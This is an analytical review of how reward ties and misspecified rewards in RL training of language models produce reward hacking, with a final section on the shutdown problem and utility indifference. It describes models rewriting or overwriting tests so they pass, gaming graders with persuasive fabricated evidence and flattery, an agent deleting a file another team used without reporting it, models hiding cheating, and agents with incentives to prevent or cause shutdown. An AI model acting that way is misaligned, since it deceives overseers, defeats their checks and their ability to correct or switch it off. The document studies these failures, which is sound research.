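A model may know several ways to reach a right answer, and the checker treats them all alike. Rad and colleagues show that training still favours one of them. If y is a method's share of the right answers, y changes at a rate proportional to

y · (y − S),

where S is the sum of the squared shares of all the methods. With shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, S is 0.38, so only the leading method grows. With 40%, 35% and 25%, S is 0.345, so the second method also grows slightly at first. It then shrinks once the leader's growth has pushed S above its share. With unlimited training, the method that started out most common takes over completely.

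This happens because GRPO reinforces the responses it samples, and a common method turns up in more samples. This is the process Sinha and colleagues described, extended to noisy checkers. Noise slows the shift toward the more common method and the decline in wrong answers by the same factor, so the split between methods at a given failure rate doesn't depend on J. In the earlier example, two accepted answers start at 60 to 40. If the failures are all of one kind, the split reaches 97 to 3 only when the failure rate has fallen to 0.01%, so one answer can completely replace the other only if the model almost never fails.

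Under this equation, two methods with exactly equal shares would stay equal, but any lead grows. Since GRPO estimates each update from a small group of responses, chance soon creates a lead, and repeated runs may settle on different methods. Rad and colleagues compare this to genetic drift, the random change in gene frequencies in small populations. Sampling more responses per group makes the random fluctuations smaller.

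While J is positive, wrong answers do the opposite. Their shares even out as their total shrinks, which slows their elimination. If J is negative, the whole process reverses, and the most common wrong answer takes over.

### A KL penalty makes the threshold gradual

A KL penalty adds a pull back towards the starting model. In the simplest version that Rad and colleagues consider, it contributes to dp/dt the term

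−β · p(1 − p) · ln(odds of a wrong answer now / odds at the start).

Training settles where this pull balances the effect of the reward. The table shows the resulting share of wrong answers for a model that starts out wrong half the time, again with false positives and false negatives equally common.

| J | No penalty | β = 0.01η | β = 0.1η |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 100% | 82% | 56% |
| −0.01 | 100% | 62% | 51% |
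| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 0% | 38% | 49% |
| 0.05 | 0% | 18% | 44% |

Without a penalty, the final share jumps from 100% to 0% as J crosses zero. A penalty makes this change smooth, like that of the KL-regularised optimum near a tie in reward. But the balance point then depends on J, so random mistakes lower the final accuracy as well as the speed, and further training doesn't restore the lost accuracy.

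Rad and colleagues derived this without testing it, but a study that Gupta and Joshi review is consistent with it. With a KL penalty and a fixed amount of training, random errors lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 percentage points, depending on the model. The experimenters also turned off clipping, which limits the size of updates. Restoring it in a short test recovered about 6 points, so the penalty isn't the only possible cause.

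### Training on random rewards

If the reward is random, J is 0 and every policy is optimal. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models this way, giving each response a reward of 1 with probability one half, regardless of content. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, improved by 21.4 percentage points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 when trained on correct answers.

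Much of the gain came from the model writing code more often. Before training, it wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code. Answers with code were right much more often than those without. Training with random rewards raised the share with code to more than 90%. Llama and OLMo models, which had no useful habit of this kind, improved little or got worse.

Shao and colleagues attribute the change to clipping. GRPO makes several updates from each batch of responses, and clipping stops these updates from raising a token's probability further once it exceeds its old value by a set proportion. If the limit is 20%, a token that starts at 2% can't go much above 2.4%, but one that starts at 90% would have to reach 108% to hit its limit, so clipping never restricts its increases. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally often, but clipping blocks some of the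 upward pushes on rare tokens and none of those on very common ones, so the model drifts towards what it already tends to do.

When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, training for 650 steps didn't reproduce the gain. Runs with different random seeds got better or worse by chance, as expected at a tie. With clipping, they found gains of 15 to 20 points whether the probability of a reward was 0.7 or 0.001. At a probability of zero, training changed nothing, because GRPO has nothing to reinforce when all rewards are identical.

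Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this explanation in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They derive a bound on clipping's direct effect and conclude that the effect is too small to act as a learning signal. They find that clipping makes a model's outputs less varied, which *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also reports for many model families. But less variety doesn't reliably improve accuracy. Chen and colleagues see gains from random rewards in Llama models too.

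Memorised test questions may also account for part of the gain. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, reproduced the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The gains from random rewards largely vanished on the 2025 AIME, whose questions postdate the training data of all these models.

Whatever the mechanism, the reward didn't determine the direction. Rad and colleagues calculate that clipping affects learning only at second order in the learning rate, which makes it negligible when J is clearly positive or negative. At J = 0 the first-order effect disappears, so a small bias in the algorithm can determine the outcome. A drift towards existing habits helps only if the habits are good. Before training, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B used code in 92% of its answers, but it was right in 40% of those answers and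 in 62% of the answers without code.

### Loopholes that tie with right answers

J describes errors that occur at random. A loophole that the model can learn to use is different, because a wrong answer that uses it may earn the full reward every time. If few wrong answers use the loophole at first, J can start near 1 even though those few tie exactly with right answers.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), as summarised by Gupta and Joshi, built loopholes into a checker for arithmetic problems. With a correct checker, the model reached 85.6% accuracy. When the checker also accepted any answer containing the word "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%. A loophole for answers that began with "Certainly" left it at 64.3%. The model did not exploit a loophole that worked only half the time. An answer that relies on such a loophole earns 0.5 on average, so it doesn't tie with a right answer.

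In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) analyse ties of this kind, where the checker accepts every right answer and also some wrong ones, which they call hacks. The expected reward depends only on how many answers the checker accepts, so it can keep rising while hacks displace right answers. They derive two influences on the share of hacks among accepted answers. The first always favours hacks, and grows with their current share, because training reinforces whatever the checker has accepted. The second depends on how the model generalises. It adds to the growth of hacking if the changes that make right answers more likely than rejected ones also favour hacks over right answers, and can reverse that growth if those changes favour right answers over hacks.

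The share of hacks among accepted answers at the start of training can therefore determine the outcome, even when the reward is the same. In a small simulation, accuracy rose throughout training when this share was 10%, rose and then fell when it was 30%, and fell from the beginning when it was 50%.

Moya and colleagues also trained Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model, to replace a string of digits according to given rules. The checker tested only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint in which only the last two digits were right, so copying the hint passed the check. Preliminary training used a mixture of 30% right answers, 30% copied hints and 40% failures. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers to test questions, but only 2.2% were right. Copying the hint is a single habit that passes the check on every question, which may be why it became more common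 than answering correctly.

Breaking the tie required extra information. When Moya and colleagues checked whether a quarter of the accepted answers were correct and used the results to adjust the updates, 95.2% of answers ended up correct.

Natural loopholes can be less dangerous than designed ones. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied errors already present in a published set of programming tests. Gupta and Joshi report that the errors inflated the training reward, but accuracy on held-out tests didn't change, and wrongly accepted programs didn't become more common over 800 steps. These programs earned exactly the same reward as correct ones, so they could have spread, but nothing in the training process favoured them.

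### Whether reward hacking starts abruptly

Charts of reward hacking often show a long flat stretch followed by a steep rise. A smooth process can produce this shape. Suppose every 50 training steps multiply the odds of hacking by ten. A hack that starts in 0.1% of responses reaches 1% after 50 steps, 9% after 100, 50% after 150 and 91% after 200. Most of the increase happens between steps 100 and 200, although neither the reward nor the rate of growth in the odds has changed.

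Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, observed training take a less regular course. They trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on programming problems and let them overwrite the function that tested their programs. For roughly the first ten steps, the models often rewrote the tests, but their own programs couldn't pass the new ones. Then they mostly tried to solve the problems, with little success. After about step 25 they returned to rewriting the tests, now replacing them with print statements that always passed, and this soon dominated. The same three phases appeared in five runs of each model.

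A successful rewrite and a correct program earned the same reward, so they tied in optimal value. They didn't tie under the models' current policies, because the models could rarely write a correct program. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving honestly and never returned to hacking, while the weaker Llama model still returned to it. Wu and Tang then limited how many correct programs could contribute to each update. As they lowered the limit from 50 to 10, hacking took over progressively earlier in both models. The onset depended on how many honest solutions training reinforced, with no sign of a single critical value.

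The timing also varies for reasons unrelated to the reward. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) defines the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the sampled responses hack. In its 325 training runs on programming problems with two kinds of loophole, a model that hacked more before training didn't necessarily reach the onset sooner. Sampling more responses per problem or starting with easy problems could make the onset earlier. Training orders chosen with the help of the paper's simulator delayed it by 97% on average compared with four standard orders.

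The onset also varied between runs with identical settings. When Deng and colleagues used the median onset of five runs to predict the median of five more with the same settings, the typical error was 24%. A difference in onset between two single runs is therefore weak evidence that a change in the reward affected the onset.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied a language model that grades open-ended answers against written criteria. They added a bonus of 0.5 for an irrelevant feature, such as particular words or self-praise, and trained Qwen3-4B in eight settings. The model never learned to hack in two of them, and in the other six hacking began between step 68 and step 478. Hacking began earlier when the feature tended to accompany good answers from the start, because training then reinforced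 both together.

Whether hacking begins abruptly here depends partly on the definition. Wang and colleagues describe its emergence as gradual and calculate each onset with 12 different pairs of thresholds. The resulting onsets spanned only 4 steps in one setting and 142 in another. Yet in five of the six settings, the feature became much more common within 100 steps of the onset. The exception was a demanding layout that the model produced only 66% of the time even when asked for it directly. Hacking didn't require a tie in any of these settings, because an answer with the feature always earned more than an equally good answer without it.

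### Changing the reward and changing the training time

In all of these charts, the reward function stays fixed during training, whereas Xu's theorem is about the optimal policies for two slightly different rewards. So we can't conclude from a sudden rise in hacking during one run that a small change to the reward would have prevented it, or from a gradual rise that the optimum is stable.

A jump can also appear when the model's capability changes. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained agents of different capability on flawed rewards in simulated tasks such as traffic control. In some tasks, agents above a certain capability switched to a strategy that raised the training reward but sharply lowered the true one. In one case, larger networks learned to keep cars from merging onto a motorway, because this raised the average traffic speed. The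 reward was the same for small and large networks, so these thresholds aren't evidence of a tie either.

Evidence about changes to the reward itself is scarcer. Wang and colleagues varied the size of their bonus from 0.3 to 1.0. Hacking tended to start earlier with larger bonuses, but the speed at which it then spread hardly changed. All of these bonuses were positive, so the experiment never crossed the tie at a bonus of zero. Rad and colleagues did cross a tie, and accuracy fell from 13.4% at a J of 0 to 0.16% at −0.1. They tested no values of J in between, so the drop could be a jump or a steep slope. To find out which, an experimenter would have to move a reward across a tie in much smaller steps, train several copies of the same starting model at each step, and check whether the change sharpens as training gets longer.

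## Failures that do not depend on a tie

A failure does not depend on a tie if it would survive a small change to the reward. Suppose a coding assistant earns 1 when the tests pass and 0 when they fail. If it tampers with the tests, they always pass, and if it works honestly, they pass 60% of the time. Tampering then earns 1 on average and honest work earns 0.6. If every reward changes by less than 0.2, half the gap between them, tampering still earns more than 0.8 and honest work less, so tampering stays optimal.

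If tampering earns more than every alternative by some fixed margin, it remains optimal under any sufficiently small change to the reward function. The reward functions that make tampering optimal therefore fill a region with positive volume, so the rarity of exact ties is no reason to expect this failure to be rare. By contrast, when a fabricated derivation earns exactly as much as an honest one, a bonus of a billionth for honest reasoning makes the fabrication suboptimal.

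Some ties also pass the test. For example, no change to the training reward, however large, separates an assistant that is honest only during training from a fully honest one. Tampering is different, because a large enough penalty removes it.

### Measuring the gap

Honest work and tampering often tie in optimal Q, but if an assistant can't yet work perfectly, its incentive to tamper depends on the gap between the policies it can actually learn. When tampering always succeeds, this gap equals the failure rate of honest work. It is 0.4 for an assistant that passes 60% of the time, 0.05 for one that passes 95%, and zero for one that never fails. As an assistant gets better at honest work, its clear incentive to tamper therefore shrinks until the two options nearly tie.

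An average pass rate can hide large differences between problems. Suppose one assistant solves each problem 60% of the time, while another always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest. Both can tell which problems they are able to solve. The table shows how often the optimal policy tampers as the penalty for tampering increases.

| Penalty for tampering | Assistant that solves each problem 60% of the time | Assistant that always solves 60% of problems and never the rest |
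|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% of problems | Anywhere from 40% to 100% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 40% |
| 1.1 | 0% | 0% |

For the second assistant, a tiny penalty on tampering removes all tampering on the problems it can solve, because honest work and tampering had the same reward there. On the other problems, the reward for tampering is 1 higher than for an honest failure, so only a penalty above 1 makes an honest failure the better choice. A single model can therefore cheat on some problems because the rewards tie and on others because tampering has a higher reward, and a small change to the reward would remove only the cheating that depends on a tie.

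Imperfect detection makes the difference larger. If a checker catches 10% of tampering, the penalty for each caught case must be more than 4 to close a gap of 0.4. If the two behaviours tie, any penalty is enough at any detection rate above zero, as long as the checker never penalises honest work.

### When two rewards can disagree

Bad behaviour can be strictly optimal only if the training reward ranks some policies differently from the true reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) studies how easily this happens. It calls two reward functions hackable if some change of policy raises the value under one and lowers it under the other. Otherwise the pair is unhackable, and improving a policy on the training reward can never make it worse on the true reward.

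Their main example is a robot that cleans any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each room is truly worth 1. A proxy that assigns 1 to the attic, 1 to the bedroom and 0 to the kitchen is unhackable, because no combination that scores higher than another on the proxy is truly worth less. A proxy that assigns value only to the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which are together worth more.

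Ignoring small differences can cause the same problem. If the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that assigns 1 to each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, that proxy is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, even though they are worth only 2.5.

These examples assume that the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If it can also choose at random, even the first proxy becomes hackable. Cleaning the attic one time in ten earns 0.1 on the proxy and always cleaning the kitchen earns nothing, but always cleaning the kitchen earns ten times as much true reward.

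Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all randomised policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or if one of them gives every policy the same value. If two rewards point in different directions in the space of visit counts, some small step raises one and lowers the other. Any set of policies with volume in that space contains policies that differ by such a step. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal on the proxy, or nearly deterministic, doesn't rule this out, because those sets have volume too.

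For any finite set of policies that don't all have the same visit counts, there is an unhackable proxy that neither gives every policy the same value nor ranks them all exactly as the true reward does. Skalse and colleagues find one by gradually changing the true reward and stopping when two policies have equal value, just before their order reverses. If no two policies are equally good under the true reward, an unhackable proxy that ranks them differently must contain a tie. In the cleaning example with rooms worth 1, 1.5 and 2, the unhackable proxy gave each room a reward of 1. This tie prevents hacking, but any increase in the attic's reward, even to 1.001, would rank the attic above the bedroom and make the proxy hackable.

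Hackability is a weak warning, though. A robot that maximises the altered proxy still cleans all three rooms, which is also best under the true reward. The definition treats the two rewards alike, so a proxy can count as hackable because of policies with low proxy reward and high true reward, which training is unlikely to find. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to lead to hacking. Their theorem shows that almost every proxy misranks some policies, but the policy a proxy ranks first may still be good.

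### Small average errors and large regret

In a post on their ICML paper, Lukas Fluri and colleagues (2025) ask when a low average error in a learned reward guarantees low regret for the policy that this proxy ranks first. Regret measures how bad a policy is under the true reward, from 0 for the best possible policy to 1 for the worst.

They start with a reassuring theorem. If the reward model's training data include every action in every state with some positive probability, there is a level of average error low enough to guarantee low regret. To keep regret below a limit L, it is sufficient that the average error, as a share of the reward's range, is less than

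(1 − γ)/√2 · (range of policy values / range of rewards) · D · L,

where D is the probability of the rarest state-action pair in the data. The range of policy values is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the range of rewards, so the factors before D come to at most 0.71. If the rarest pair has a probability of one in a million and L is 0.1, the average error must be below about 0.00000007. Fluri and colleagues also show that this bound is tight up to a factor of √2, so a cleverer proof couldn't relax it much.

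With a more realistic level of error, a rare kind of response can cause a large failure. The paper's example is a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb, but could give a harmful answer with a cat emoji in place of every space. Suppose a refusal deserves a score of 1 and a harmful answer 0, and harmful answers with emojis make up 0.01% of the data. A reward model that wrongly scores them at 2 and is right about everything else has an average error of only 0.0002. The optimal policy under this model always gives the harmful answer with emojis, so its regret is 1.

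This failure easily passes the survival test. The harmful answer scores one point higher than the refusal, so it stays optimal as long as every score changes by less than 0.5. The learned reward's error is small on average but large for one kind of response, whereas Xu's discontinuity theorem concerns changes that are small for every response. A learned reward can therefore have a low error on held-out comparisons without being a small perturbation of the true reward in Xu's sense.

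Collecting data more carefully may not be enough. If there are 10,000 harmful styles with no responses in common, at least one of them makes up no more than 0.01% of any dataset. Fluri and colleagues prove that if there are enough harmful policies with no responses in common, every data distribution allows high regret at a given level of average error. A similar result holds for regularised training, including with a KL penalty, although the harmful responses must then be rarer in the data.

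These are worst-case results. Under Fluri and colleagues' definition, a single bad reward model that fits the data makes a dataset unsafe, even if ordinary training would almost never produce that model. They note that deep learning often does better than its worst case, and they leave open how much of the misbehaviour in real systems comes from errors of this kind.

### Treating means as ends

A proxy can also go wrong by rewarding steps towards a goal as if they were valuable in themselves. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a three-state example in which very little of this is enough to cause failure. The agent starts in a common state, where it earns 0. Each time it tries to leave, it has a small chance ε of reaching a second state, the means, where it earns −1. From there it can stay or move on to the goal, where it earns a large reward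 M before returning to the common state.

When ε = 0.001 and M = 100, an agent that always pursues the goal needs about 1,002 steps per round and earns 99, so it averages 0.099 per step. An agent that stays at the means forever averages −1, the worst possible result.

The means has a negative reward but a high value, about 98.8 relative to the common state, because the goal is one step away. Marklund and colleagues say that a proxy conflates reward and value to degree β if it is equivalent to (1 − β) times the reward plus β times the value. The table shows what happens as β increases.

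| Degree of conflation β | Proxy average from pursuing the goal | Proxy average from staying at the means | Optimal policy under the proxy | Its true average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.099 | −1 | Pursue the goal | 0.099 |
| 1% | 0.100 | −0.002 | Pursue the goal | 0.099 |
| 2% | 0.101 | 0.996 | Stay at the means | −1 |
| 5% | 0.104 | 3.99 | Stay at the means | −1 |

The two policies tie at about 1.1%, so the true reward is close to a tie boundary relative to the size of its rewards. A slightly wrong proxy can cross that boundary, but the resulting failure doesn't depend on staying near it. At 2%, staying at the means leads by about 0.9 and would remain optimal if every proxy reward changed by less than 0.44. An engineer who examined only the 2% proxy would therefore find no near-tie between the two policies.

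Reward learning can produce this confusion because people judge actions partly by what they expect to follow. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may dislike vegetables but want to stay healthy. Marklund and colleagues analyse a standard method that treats such choices as judgements of immediate reward. They prove that if people compare single moves from the same state, the method conflates reward and value completely and, with unlimited data, learns the value function up to a constant. If people compare longer sequences, it learns a mixture of reward and value.

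One example comes from a 2018 study of Atari games. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward was high near the top of the ladder, and the trained agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. In an older case, an agent learning to ride a bicycle earned reward for getting closer to its destination and learned to circle it without arriving.

An environment is sensitive to this error when the agent can't return often to states with high reward and can spend a lot of time in states with high value but low reward. The theorem about slight conflation covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect their exact definition of conflation to be too strict for real systems. They don't address the empirical question of how much conflation the reward models of language models contain.

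### The tie in Xu's incomplete-reward proposition

Xu explains cheating and disobedience with his proposition about incomplete rewards, which assumes that the truly better action is tied for best under the training reward. In the coding example with a gap of 0.4, honest work isn't optimal in training, so the proposition doesn't apply, even though tampering is clearly worse than honest work.

A small extension of Xu's argument covers the case where cheating earns more training reward than honest work. For a fixed policy, an action's advantage under the true reward is the sum of its advantages under the training reward and under the missing part. Xu's assumption makes the first term zero. Here the first term is negative for honest work, but a policy that cheats is still suboptimal under the true reward when the second term outweighs the first. In the example, switching from tampering to honest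 work loses 0.4 in training reward. With the true rewards used earlier, where tampering is worth −1 and an honest failure 0, the missing part favours honest work by 2, so the true advantage of honest work is 1.6.

The extended result holds without a tie, and neither version involves a discontinuity. Both compare one policy under two rewards and don't cover what would happen if the training reward changed slightly. So when Xu uses this proposition alone to explain a failure, he shows why the policy is bad but not that it is unstable.

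### Test tampering in o3-mini

The reports of cheating that Xu reinterprets include an experiment on OpenAI's o3-mini models. In reinforcement learning on coding tasks, a weak grader checked only whether the tests passed. The model learned to alter the tests, and the rate at which it tried to cheat rose to nearly 80%. The policy trained with a strong grader, which penalised tampering, didn't cheat.

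Xu convincingly describes cheating as a rational response to an incomplete reward. Successfully changing the tests earned the same as honest work on tasks that the model always solved honestly, so the two were tied there, but it earned more on tasks where honest attempts often failed. Sets of difficult coding tasks usually include many where honest attempts often fail, so much of the cheating would probably have continued after a small change in the reward. Xu doesn't report the honest pass rates needed to determine how much.

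The comparison between graders doesn't settle it either. The strong grader made a large change, from ignoring tampering to penalising it, and this could remove cheating whether or not it was tied with honest work. A penalty of 0.01 would have been more informative. If it had removed most of the cheating, that would have been evidence for a tie. (Penalties have another drawback, since penalising the visible signs of cheating can lead a model to hide it.)

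### Lost instructions

A study by Fu and colleagues (2025), which Xu also cites, is a better candidate for a tie. They trained Qwen models to reason by rewarding correct answers, then measured how often the models obeyed every constraint in a request. The results below are averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Obeyed every constraint, before and after | Correct answers, before and after |
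|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.00% → 9.52% | 1.21% → 14.58% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.95% → 10.48% | 13.59% → 28.39% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 9.28% → 8.33% | 18.91% → 24.88% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 9.76% → 7.85% | 20.68% → 32.61% |

The reward gave nothing for obedience, so if a model can answer correctly whether or not it obeys, its obedient and disobedient correct answers tie. Xu recommends breaking the tie with a bonus for obedience.

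A tie alone doesn't explain why obedience fell. Suppose a third of a model's correct answers obey every constraint. If training favours correct answers but otherwise keeps their starting proportions, a third of its correct answers will still obey afterwards. Overall obedience could fall because constraints make problems harder, for instance when a length limit cuts the reasoning short. Obedient answers would then be correct less often, so disobedient answers would get more reward on average, and a tiny bonus for obedience wouldn't close the gap. Or the optimiser may drift towards one kind of correct answer even though the reward treats them equally. The averages are compatible with either explanation.

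Most of the constraint violations were also present before this training. The 7-billion-parameter model already broke at least one constraint in 84% of its answers, and reinforcement learning raised this to about 90%. In the other three models the change was less than two percentage points. These figures compare the same models before and after a long period of training, so they offer no evidence that a slight change in the reward causes a jump in behavior.

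### Persuasion and flattery

Rewards learned from human feedback can favour bad behaviour because the people giving the feedback sometimes do. In a 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues, training on human feedback raised performance as judged by human evaluators by 9.4 points, while actual performance fell by 1.8 points. The models had become more convincing by fabricating evidence and making consistent but fallacious arguments.

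Xu suggests that the policy jumped from a faithful style to a persuasive one, and cites his theorem about uniform choice among tied actions. These figures give no evidence of a tie. If evaluators accept a confident wrong answer 60% of the time and an honest admission of doubt 20% of the time, bluffing has a 40-point advantage. It would remain optimal if each acceptance rate changed by less than 20 points.

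The same problem may contain a tie, but between different answers. If evaluators can't tell a persuasive correct answer from a persuasive wrong one, both earn the same reward. A small bonus for verified accuracy would then be enough to favour the correct answer on questions the model can answer. On questions it can't, the bonus would have to make up the difference in reward between bluffing and admitting doubt.

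Xu also cites the excessive flattery that OpenAI reported in GPT-4o in 2025 as an example of a sudden shift in style. He gives no reward values for before or after the shift, so the case doesn't support a tie as the cause over the simpler possibility that the training signal clearly favoured flattery. A sudden change between two releases doesn't show that the change in reward was small, because developers can alter several parts of training at once.

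### A slightly altered safety reward

Xu's own experiments come closer to testing his theory. He started from a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct, an open model that handles text and images. He then trained it on prompts about safety, human values and general tasks, and a separate reward model scored each kind.

To apply his theorems, Xu assumes that the language model combines these scores into one effective reward,

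R(s, a) = w₁(s)R₁(s, a) + w₂(s)R₂(s, a) + w₃(s)R₃(s, a),

where the weights depend on the context and add up to 1. If a prompt is half about safety, a change of 0.02 in the safety score alters the effective reward by 0.01. Because the weights can't exceed 1, small changes to the reward models always produce small changes in the effective reward, and the earlier results about ties then apply to it.

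In the first comparison, he trained two models on the same data and changed only the safety reward model, which he describes as a slight modification. The models differed noticeably across a range of safety and human-value benchmarks. In the second, he kept all the reward models and removed about 200 prompts that annotators had found hard to classify as unsafe or normal. This also changed performance considerably.

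Xu presents the first result as strong evidence that a small perturbation can shift the final policy, but he doesn't report how much the safety scores changed. A change that looks small in the code or training data could alter some scores a lot, as the chatbot example shows. He also doesn't report repeated runs or random seeds, so we can't tell how much two models trained with identical rewards would have differed. This variation can be substantial, and Xu names training noise as a source of differences between runs. Retraining the first model with a new seed would have given a baseline.

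The second comparison falls outside Xu's theory, which holds the weights fixed while the reward models change. Here the reward models stayed the same and the data changed. Xu plausibly suggests that the data affect how a model weighs its rewards, but his theorems don't cover changes in those weights. He is more cautious about a similar experiment by Liang and colleagues, in which leaving out a whole dataset changed performance on several tasks, and acknowledges that the change in the effective reward might not have been small.

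Near-ties are still a reasonable explanation for the second result. Helpfulness and safety conflict on prompts at the border between unsafe and normal, so the best helpful answer and the best refusal may have similar effective rewards there. The training settings would also have amplified small differences. The KL coefficient was 0.001, and at the regularised optimum a change of 0.01 in a reward gap multiplies the odds between two answers by about 22,000. The true factor depends on how training rescales the rewards, and a single pass through the data probably stops well short of the optimum. Even a factor of 22,000 changes behaviour only where the original gap was also tiny, so measuring the gaps on the benchmark prompts would test the explanation.

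Xu writes in his limitations section that the framework's quantitative predictions lack systematic empirical validation. This describes the evidence more fairly than his earlier claim that the experiments confirm the theory.

### How much cheating varies between current agents

Models released in 2026 differ widely in how often they cheat. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. One of its benchmarks measures how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The highest rate was 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

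The scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. Faisal describes one agent that had to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this. Deleting the file achieved the stated goal, so the agent would have received full reward if the reward had measured only freed space.

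The spread shows that training capable agents need not produce a high rate of cheating. It doesn't show whether the worst models cheat because of a tie, because the tests record behaviour after training, and finding the gap would require the rewards each developer used. Models also differ in ability, and an agent that can finish a task honestly has less to gain from a shortcut.

Different patterns of behaviour can also produce the same average rate. A model that cheats in 18.6% of runs might cheat every time in about five of the 25 scenarios and never in the rest, as we would expect if training had produced a clear preference in each situation. Or it might cheat in roughly a fifth of the runs of every scenario, which could happen if it had kept a mixture of tied behaviours. Results for each scenario would help distinguish these patterns, although five repetitions per variant give only a rough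 estimate of each rate.

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Most of them didn't admit it when asked. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* counts an action as cheating if it goes outside the scope of the task or breaks an explicit rule, and notes that nobody prompted the models to cheat. The institute treats its rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some violations.

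## Shutdown and obedience as exact ties

In the failures discussed so far, ties caused trouble by letting a bad policy score as well as a good one. With shutdown, designers may want a tie. An agent that values continuing to run more than shutting down has a reason to stop people from switching it off, and one that values shutting down more has a reason to make them switch it off. An agent that values both exactly the same has neither reason.

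Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues describe the shutdown problem in *Corrigibility* (2015). They want an agent that shuts down when its programmers press a button, does nothing to prevent or cause the press, ensures that any agents it builds also obey the button, and otherwise pursues its goals. They don't expect real systems to have such buttons, but they use the problem as a simple model of whether an AI system will accept correction.

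### Setting the two values equal

The agent in their model maximises expected utility, a number that rates outcomes by the agent's own goals. The agent acts once, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. Its utility depends on its normal goal unless the programmers press the button, in which case it gets a fixed utility for shutting down. Soares and colleagues prove that if this fixed utility is too low, the agent will accept a loss to prevent the press, and if it is too high, the agent will accept a loss to bring the press about. It might even deliberately cause harm to alarm the programmers into pressing the button.

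Suppose the programmers will press the button with probability 50%, and the agent can lower this to 10% or raise it to 90% without giving anything up.

| Value of continuing | Value of shutting down | Leave the button alone | Prevent a press | Cause a press | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | All three tie |
| 10.01 | 10 | 10.005 | 10.009 | 10.001 | Prevent |
| 10 | 10.01 | 10.005 | 10.001 | 10.009 | Cause |

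Adding 0.01 to either value makes the agent interfere. Even when the values are equal, the agent has no reason to prefer leaving the button alone, because all three actions tie.

The wanted behaviour is more stable if tampering itself lowers the agent's utility. Suppose tampering loses the agent 0.1 whatever happens next. When both outcomes are worth 10, leaving the button alone is then strictly optimal. Tampering changes the probability of a press by 40 percentage points, so it gains 0.4 times the difference between the two values, which exceeds 0.1 only if they differ by more than 0.25. If tampering loses the agent only 0.001, the limit falls to 0.0025. Soares and colleagues note in a footnote that rough equality may be enough when manipulation loses the agent a lot of utility, but the values have to match more closely as that loss shrinks.

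A fixed payoff can't keep the values equal for long, because the value of continuing changes. An agent that wins the lottery, for instance, suddenly has much more to lose from shutdown. Utility indifference, a technique from Stuart Armstrong, deals with this by adding a correction to the shutdown payoff:

correction = expected normal utility without a press − expected shutdown utility with a press.

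If continuing is worth 12 and shutting down is worth 3, the correction is 9. If the value of continuing then rises to 1,000, the correction rises to 997. Because the correction always equals the difference, the tie holds however valuable continuing becomes, although a mistake in the correction would still break it. Soares and colleagues prove that an agent with the right correction won't give up any value, however small, just to change the probability that the shutdown button is pressed.

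Such an agent can still behave badly. Suppose it is writing software for construction machinery, and making the machines obey the shutdown button would lower normal utility by 0.001. Leaving this feature out makes shutdown worse by 1,000, but the correction adds back the full 1,000, so the agent leaves it out. *Human Control* (2023) therefore models the agent's decision to obey separately from the shutdown itself, which also requires any subagents to stop.

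The correction can also reward an agent for avoiding bad news. Suppose a coin toss will give the agent 10 for heads and 0 for tails, so watching the toss is worth 5. The agent could first build a device that presses the button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected utility without a press is 10. Since the correction makes a press worth the same amount, building the device is worth 10. Soares and colleagues think a different way of calculating the expectation might fix this. They are less hopeful about the machinery problem, because the method works by making up for whatever the agent loses in a shutdown.

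### Thornley's three theorems

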